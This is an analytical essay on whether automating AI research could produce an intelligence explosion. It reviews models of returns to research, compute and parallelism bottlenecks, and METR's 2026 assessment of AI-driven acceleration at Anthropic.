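Efficiency can't keep doubling forever, so any acceleration has to end. No program will make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert, for example. Sorting and matrix multiplication have proven limits, but nobody has proved a useful one for AI in general. Forethought estimates how far current AI is from the limit by using the human brain as an intermediate point.

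By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which leaves four orders of magnitude to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Since both numbers are rough, Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

It then lists ways in which a program might learn more efficiently than a brain:

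| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Closer coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

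The largest item comes from the Chinchilla result, which suggests training on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which Forethought treats as parameters, but it receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years if each second counts as one. By the Chinchilla formula, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less compute.

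The seven gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

The comparison with the brain is doubtful. A second of sight and sound contains far more information than one token, so the brain may have much more data to learn from than the calculation implies. The 10²⁴ FLOP also cover only one person's lifetime, not the evolution that shaped the brain, an omission similar to the accounting problem with distilled models. Forethought itself notes that the total is much larger than any gain on record. It cites a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years and knows of no examples that are much bigger.

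The estimate shows that large gains are conceivable, but not that researchers could find them, especially on fixed hardware. Forethought says its estimate of the distance to the ceiling is massively uncertain and involves a fair amount of guesswork, which seems right.

### From acceleration to an S-curve

Forethought builds the ceiling into its simulation by reducing r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after one-sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, that happens after less than two orders of magnitude of progress. Progress speeds up until r reaches 1 and slows down afterwards, so it follows an S-curve.

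The steady fall in r is an assumption, and Forethought says it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or collapse much earlier if further gains require experiments too large for the available machines.

The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Forethought assumes that software progress then jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. It bases this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply a 10-fold jump on average, and partly on a simple economic formula, which gives a 15-fold one.

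It sampled the uncertain inputs many times and recorded how much progress occurred in the fastest period. "Three years of progress" here means three years at the recent pace of overall AI progress, including growth in compute. That is roughly the progress from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
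| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These probabilities are weaker evidence about the research loop than they seem. The simulation assumes that software has recently supplied half of all progress, so software has to advance six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. Under Forethought's assumptions, the initial jump alone has about a 60% chance of being that large. The table's figure of 57% is close to this because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. It would be nearly the same if progress jumped once and then continued at a constant pace.

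In a run with all the median values, the pace rises by no more than about a third after the initial jump. The feedback loop matters more for the extreme outcomes. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21%, compared with 41% in the simulation, and there would be no chance of ten years of progress in four months.

Starting with a sudden jump also ignores the progress that less capable AI systems would make beforehand. They might find many of the easier improvements and leave less for their successors. Forethought tried a version in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. The rise is probably due to the inputs, since this version starts further from the ceiling and with a median r of 1.7.

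Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast. It rules out a factor of 30 unless there is a fundamentally new approach to AI. This is much slower than some earlier predictions, such as Yudkowsky's, which allowed for an intelligence explosion lasting anywhere from years to seconds.

### Objections to a long explosion

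One objection is that the whole calculation consists of guesses. Forethought largely agrees, describing the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and putting little faith in the specific numbers. But it notes that the broad conclusion held in the gradual version and in another that allowed for the time needed to train each new model. These versions share most of their inputs with the original, so their agreement is weak support for the conclusion.

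Ho and Whitfill think more theory and statistical analysis of existing data would add little. They suggest experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and counting the useful algorithms each group finds. This would directly measure how many discoveries researchers can make with limited compute, which a feedback loop on fixed hardware depends on. They concede that testing whether the discoveries work at the largest scale would take as much compute as a leading training run, which few organisations can afford.

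According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a more specific objection in 2025, arguing that an explosion was unlikely to continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about 3.3 doublings. In the earlier worked example, a gain of that size would shorten the doubling time from six months to about four if r were 1.2, and to about two if r were 2. The acceleration would end after a year or so.

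Forethought expects an explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude, but in its median case r falls below 1 after less than two. The two sides therefore disagree less about how long progress would accelerate than about how far it would go in total. In Forethought's model, progress after r falls below 1 slows only gradually and is still several times as fast as before automation. Erdil and Barnett's limit would rule out most of those later gains.

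Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers how badly AI researchers would need more compute as well as more ideas. It quotes an Epoch AI post saying that the length of an explosion depends crucially on how strongly experiments and insight rely on each other, and that Epoch AI's writers knew of no good estimate of this for AI research.

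## What could hold the research loop back

The threshold at r = 1 comes from a calculation in which AI systems do all the research and progress depends only on how many are working. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that research also needs compute for experiments and data for training. If either grows too slowly, software progress may slow no matter how many AI researchers there are.

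### Compute for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it, which requires chips. Whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (not the S-shaped function σ(x) used earlier). It measures how much a company changes its ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes. If researchers' wages double while the price of compute stays the same, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because compute is a poor replacement for researchers.

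The usual formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is research compute and L is labour, human or AI. The table starts from K = L = 1 and keeps compute fixed.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

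Below σ = 1, research output has a ceiling, but the ceiling may be high. With σ = 0.8, research could become 16 times as fast before the shortage of chips stopped it from speeding up further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a lasting acceleration on fixed hardware requires for each range of σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before.
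- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research. With a weight of two-thirds, r would have to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves.

To estimate σ, they collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much of it per employee. When they instead measured compute by how many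 experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the formula, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The same data can make compute and staff look like good or poor substitutes for each other, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose, for example, that the price of a FLOP halves while a company's largest training run grows tenfold, so a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, it has become cheaper and the company has shifted spending from staff to compute, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for staff. If compute is measured in full-size experiments, it has become more expensive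 and the company still spends a larger share on it, which suggests that staff are a poor substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the FLOP version were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed drastically. However, the experiments version relies on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42, but the two estimates are still on opposite sides of 1.

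The disagreement is over whether AI research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. Tom Davidson doubts it does, because progress didn't slow as runs of that size became rarer. He also expects abundant AI labour to get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones.

If researchers can learn as much from an experiment one-thousandth the size of the largest run, they can run 1,000 times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's formula, multiplying the number of experiments by a fixed factor raises the ceiling without removing it. Davidson's argument therefore supports a lasting acceleration when σ is below 1 only if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments. This seems possible for a while, which is a reason to expect a shortage of chips to slow the loop gradually rather than stop it at the start.

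Training data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite an argument that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, which would prevent a shortage. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments for reinforcement learning as companies have now. These environments would help most with skills that a program can check.

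### Tasks that only people can do

Companies still need people for part of the research. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which AI can do. In this model, capability means the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means the research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute. Both meanings are narrower than usual. Getting better at a task AI could already do counts as efficiency, and efficiency refers to the compute used for running AI researchers, not for training them.

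Suppose efficiency rises without limit while people remain necessary for a share h of the tasks. Research output can then reach at most

h^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about six times the human level, and if it can do 90%, about 370 times. Economists call this a Baumol effect: when some tasks speed up enormously, the slow ones come to determine the total.

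Greater capability without greater efficiency fails for a different reason. If AI learns to do new tasks but gets no more output from each chip, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The supply of AI labour stays constant while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Neither kind of improvement can replace the other, and in the long run the slower one determines the rate of progress.

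Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the human-only share h shrinks. As before, λ measures how much extra effort adds to the pace of research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing each left side by its right side gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β). Both must exceed 1, which means that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the output of a unit of compute and more than double the ceiling that the human-only tasks impose.

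To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli compared growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. For the capability returns, he used METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, based on the time people needed for METR's tasks. He then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs.

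| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability.

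The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency has the lower returns of the two in 80% of the draws, and it is the only condition that fails in 37%. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The central estimate of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that small choices can push it to either side. It comes from four estimates of efficiency growth. One of these, about 9% a year, counts only the training gains that don't depend on scale, and using it alone would reduce the efficiency returns to about 0.1. If compute for experiments counts as a research input, the returns fall to about 0.8. Otherwise the model leaves out experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.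 In the other direction, the model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better judgement than any person about what to research.

The capability estimate looks safer but is also weakly supported. The 60% figure comes from only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took one to four hours would lower the central estimate of capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4.

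METR's tasks may also be easier for AI than real research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, their success rate was 80% on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. On METR's tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours at the same success rate. Researchers may give newer models harder work of the same length, which would hide some improvement. But if the length of real research tasks that models can handle isn't growing, capability rather than efficiency would be holding the loop back.

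The loop as a whole is currently too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, according to two cruder calculations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9% since the first coding agents, though it has been rising. Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now. Even so, two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a note for METR that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

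### Many agents on the same problem

The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling the pace of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1, four times as many if λ = 0.5, 32 times as many if λ = 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if λ = 0.1.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports an estimate by Toby Ord of Oxford University that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. A value in that range would not by itself stop an explosion, because estimates of r from past research already include the effect of duplication. They compare the growth of research effort with its results. The loop would be at risk if λ fell as the number of agents grew far beyond the size of any human team.

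Naam argued in October 2026 that this already happens on hard problems. In the experiments he reviewed, adding agents mostly solves the same problems faster, while the ability to solve harder ones rises very slowly or levels off. He reads the clearest evidence from larger teams as fitting returns that are logarithmic at best, with each doubling of agents adding no more than the one before. He contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That is a λ of about 1.4, which means a large team would achieve more than its members could separately.

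Acceleration would eventually stop if research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Suppose each doubling of efficiency requires 1.41 times as much research as the last and doubles the number of agents, but research output starts at 1 and rises by only 1 each time the number of agents doubles. The next few doublings of efficiency come faster than the first, but the seventh takes 14% longer than the first, and the 21st takes nearly 50 times as long.

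Data from AI companies give Naam some support. Token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.1. This evidence is indirect, because a shortage of chips could also have limited the experiments, and researchers use AI for much besides running experiments.

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic found in tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that going from one agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement. Within two hours, a team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes reasoning tests in which a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team with the same total compute, because teams lose information each time they pass work on.

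Even the best-known success of a large team of AI agents is weak evidence that large teams help. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on such teams at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of the success to teamwork and said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because it would cost too much.

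But most of this evidence concerns the quality of the answer to one problem, while the research loop depends on how many useful improvements a company finds each month. Naam accepts that the number of independent jobs completed can grow in proportion to the number of agents, and AI companies have many separate questions to investigate. Finding the same improvement sooner also matters, because it improves the next model sooner. Brown doesn't expect teams of agents to speed up AI research 100-fold any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

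In September 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley reported that teams of AI agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time. Only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, and much of AI research consists of such tasks.

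Automation could also provide faster researchers, as well as more of them. Patel estimates that an AI researcher working 10 times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work each week. A faster researcher doesn't duplicate its own work, but it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues more generally in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort people or machines can use productively, however much they have. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because someone has to find, build and test each improvement. Better ways of coordinating agents raise the limit, as do tools such as accurate simulators.

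The outcome then depends on how fast this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual threshold for r still applies. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep it rising indefinitely. Trammell thinks automation might bring a large one-time jump in the limit, because copies of a model can share everything they learn. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

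Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* roughly estimates, from a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in early 2026 could advance an optimisation problem as far as a month of professional effort would before getting stuck. Although one agent could be as good as one person, adding a second agent helped less than adding a second person. If this pattern holds, each new model will make the improvements it can, and further progress will have to wait for a stronger model.

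### Waiting for new models

A stronger model takes time to train. Engineers can apply some improvements at once, such as faster code for running an existing model, but a better training method doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until a new model has been trained with it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models progress as a series of development cycles and finds that, once research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits how quickly the gains can build up.

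Suppose each model takes three months to train and the previous one does the research in the meantime. Without the training delay, an r of 2 and a first doubling of six months would make efficiency infinite after 20.5 months. With the delay, efficiency stays finite at every date, because the research done in any three months depends only on models that already exist. Growth can still accelerate and become very fast, since each training run can include more improvements than the last, but the curve is closer to a double exponential than a hyperbola.

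Training runs could also get shorter. If efficiency quadruples, a developer can train the next model in half the time on the same machines and still use twice as much effective compute. Better methods have already greatly reduced training time in the NanoGPT speedrun. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into six months, and training time would no longer keep efficiency finite.

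The runs would stop shrinking long before that. Trammell points out that training consists partly of calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening this chain of steps takes a technological advance, such as faster chips. Developers also have to choose between finishing sooner and training a more capable model, because they can't use the same efficiency gain for both.

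### Help from the rest of the economy

All these bottlenecks are tighter when hardware is fixed and AI companies can rely only on their own software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops both restrictions. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Automation also raises the economy's output, part of which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

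Cunningham and colleagues build on this work with a simple way to add up the loops. A loop's strength is the product of the effects along it, and an acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.9% through software research alone, which is too weak by itself. Suppose the same 1% rise also increases a company's revenue by 0.5%, and the company uses the money to rent more compute, which speeds up discovery by 0.3% for every 1% increase in revenue. This second loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which brings the total to 1.05, enough to sustain the acceleration.

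*Recursive Criticality* finds a similar effect among companies. If they share their improvements, research as a whole can amplify itself even when no single company's research would.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, growth in the model reaches a singularity, where the formula goes to infinity. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's on capability.

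The simulation is good evidence that loops too weak to explode separately can explode together. The date of such an explosion is much less certain. The simulation starts from complete automation of software research, although OpenAI's models still needed help with some 15-minute tasks in July 2026. Trammell adds that models like this simulation have so far left out limits on how much research can happen in parallel. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so an explosion that depends on them would be slower than one in software alone.

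Rising costs could also slow the economic loop. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Companies can keep accelerating only while their revenue, or their investors' money, grows faster than the cost of each unit of progress.

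## Whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up

Arguments about bottlenecks are about the expected effects of AI taking over more research. Since late 2026 there has also been evidence of the effects so far, most of it from one company.

AI progress counts as speeding itself up only if its growth rate rises, faster growth in compute doesn't explain the rise, and the rate keeps rising as the AI improves. A company can meet the first condition without any feedback by buying chips at a faster pace. If AI coding tools give a company one large speedup and its progress then continues at the new pace, it meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

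### The choice of scale

Most of the evidence measures capability rather than efficiency at a fixed task. It comes largely from indices that combine many benchmarks.

The choice of scale can create or remove a bend in an index of AI capabilities. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data may be only ordinal, meaning that the data can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Suppose three models come out six months apart, with time horizons of one, two and four hours. The second gain is twice the first in hours, but the two gains are equal in doublings. Epoch AI's capabilities index is closer to counting doublings, since by a rule of thumb that Naam cites, five points on it correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore means that horizons are growing exponentially, and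 an upward bend means that their doubling time is shrinking.

If one company takes a year to get from one score to another, and a second company later goes between the same two scores in six months, the second was faster on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. A single company's record doesn't allow this comparison, because the company passes each level only once. Saying that a company has doubled its pace therefore means assuming that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

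### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

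The main public result comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which includes some benchmarks that are not public. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

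According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, METR had reasons to expect less acceleration. Returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the staff who worked on the project hold the twofold estimate, but the staff still disagree among themselves.

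METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Its doubled pace is about 1.7 times that.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began a year earlier. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. It also began at about the time that Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Employees' reports of large gains in their own productivity also suggest that Claude contributed, though METR found these reports hard to interpret.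 Researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant, but by August it was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the argument for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence from the report of about 100 pages that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

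KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, although AI companies give METR access to their models, METR doesn't accept payment for such work and was free to publish its conclusions. Its judgement therefore deserves weight. The public can examine the claim that the index began rising faster, but has to trust METR on the claim that AI is the main cause.

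METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data. It found none that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR has little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Even if the finding is right, it shows only that progress can continue for a year. Continued acceleration would also require high enough returns to research.

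Anthropic does not dispute the size of the change. Its safety policy commits it to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development once it crosses a threshold, which is AI compressing two years of progress into one. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private data, Rodriguez reports, and judged that the public report understated what was happening. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that a later filing said it had. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it benefits from appearing to move fast, but it also has a reason to avoid crossing the threshold, because doing so creates costly obligations.

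### A larger model or a faster pace

Toby Ord reads the AECI scores differently, and Rodriguez considers his reading the best objection she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for such a jump, Ord finds that the pace of progress rose only 1.4-fold.

Anthropic's published figures make this plausible. The index had risen by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was only one point above. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, infers that Mythos had not sped up progress on the Opus models.

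As a rough check on Ord's figure, 1.9 times a trend of 13.6 points a year is about 26 points. Subtracting a one-time jump of 5.8 points leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old rate. The larger model could therefore explain nearly half of the extra progress.

The rest is harder to explain this way. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. METR also had the scores of three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. METR also varied the statistical method, the set of benchmarks and the models it included, and almost every version gave a result close to two. But outsiders don't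 know how large the three training runs were, so they can't rule out that greater size caused another jump among these models.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, without significant help from AI. Mythos Preview, the first large departure from the trend, is therefore poor evidence that AI progress is speeding itself up. Any benefit from using Mythos for research would show up only months later, in models like the three unreleased ones. Their high scores are what we would expect if AI were speeding up its own progress, and they are the most relevant points on the chart, but there are only three.

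### Catching up with competitors

A ratio of 1.9 can also come from an unusually low starting rate, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's recent gain looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with Anthropic's own past. This could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. A lagging company can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, and its pace should fall once it has caught up.

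Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the scale of Epoch AI's public index. Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos scored slightly above them, so he saw no acceleration for the field as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of AI research by AI, questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Mowshowitz accepts it but still thinks the right test is to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. He argues that whatever made those models score low on the index should affect Mythos too, so something must have changed if Claude no longer lags.

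Tadepalli tried to settle the question with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. The analysis is useful support because it doesn't depend on the redacted material, but it cannot show what caused the acceleration.

Combined figures for several companies can also appear to accelerate when no single company's growth does. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading AI companies' total revenue, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This looks faster than exponential, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If both keep growing at those rates, total growth approaches tenfold as Anthropic's share rises.

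The same can happen on a chart that tracks the best model from any company. Suppose one company gains 10 points a year, and another starts 20 points behind but gains 15. The second takes the lead after four years, and from then on the record rises by 15 points a year instead of 10, although neither company has sped up.

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of capability, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A change in which company led the field is unlikely to explain it, because several companies soon adopted the reasoning method. The acceleration also came before AI had visibly changed how much code Anthropic's engineers produced. The likelier cause seems to be the method itself, a new way of training and running models that people invented. If so, the growth rate can rise without AI speeding up its own development.

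### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons have a longer history and cover models from many companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, so this growth rate has roughly doubled too.

Most of the change had already happened by early 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about an earlier revision of METR's tasks, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow much faster than the whole budget. By November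 growth had not slowed, but it had not sped up further either, whereas hyperexponential growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a growth rate that rose once and then held steady.

The newest points are also the least certain, so an apparent bend at the end of the record could easily be noise. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

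In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the measure itself. He notes that a program must be able to score every task, that none of the tasks involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. The human times come from a small sample that he considers biased towards METR's own peers. These are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job, but they matter less for the growth rate. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice too long and the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank as tasks became longer.

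### Benchmarks and real research

Naam objects more directly to using benchmarks as evidence about the research loop. From Epoch AI's index and the five-point rule, he calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. In OpenAI's own research, models reached that rate only on 15-minute tasks, one-sixteenth as long. The AI 2027 scenario had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times the 15 minutes observed.

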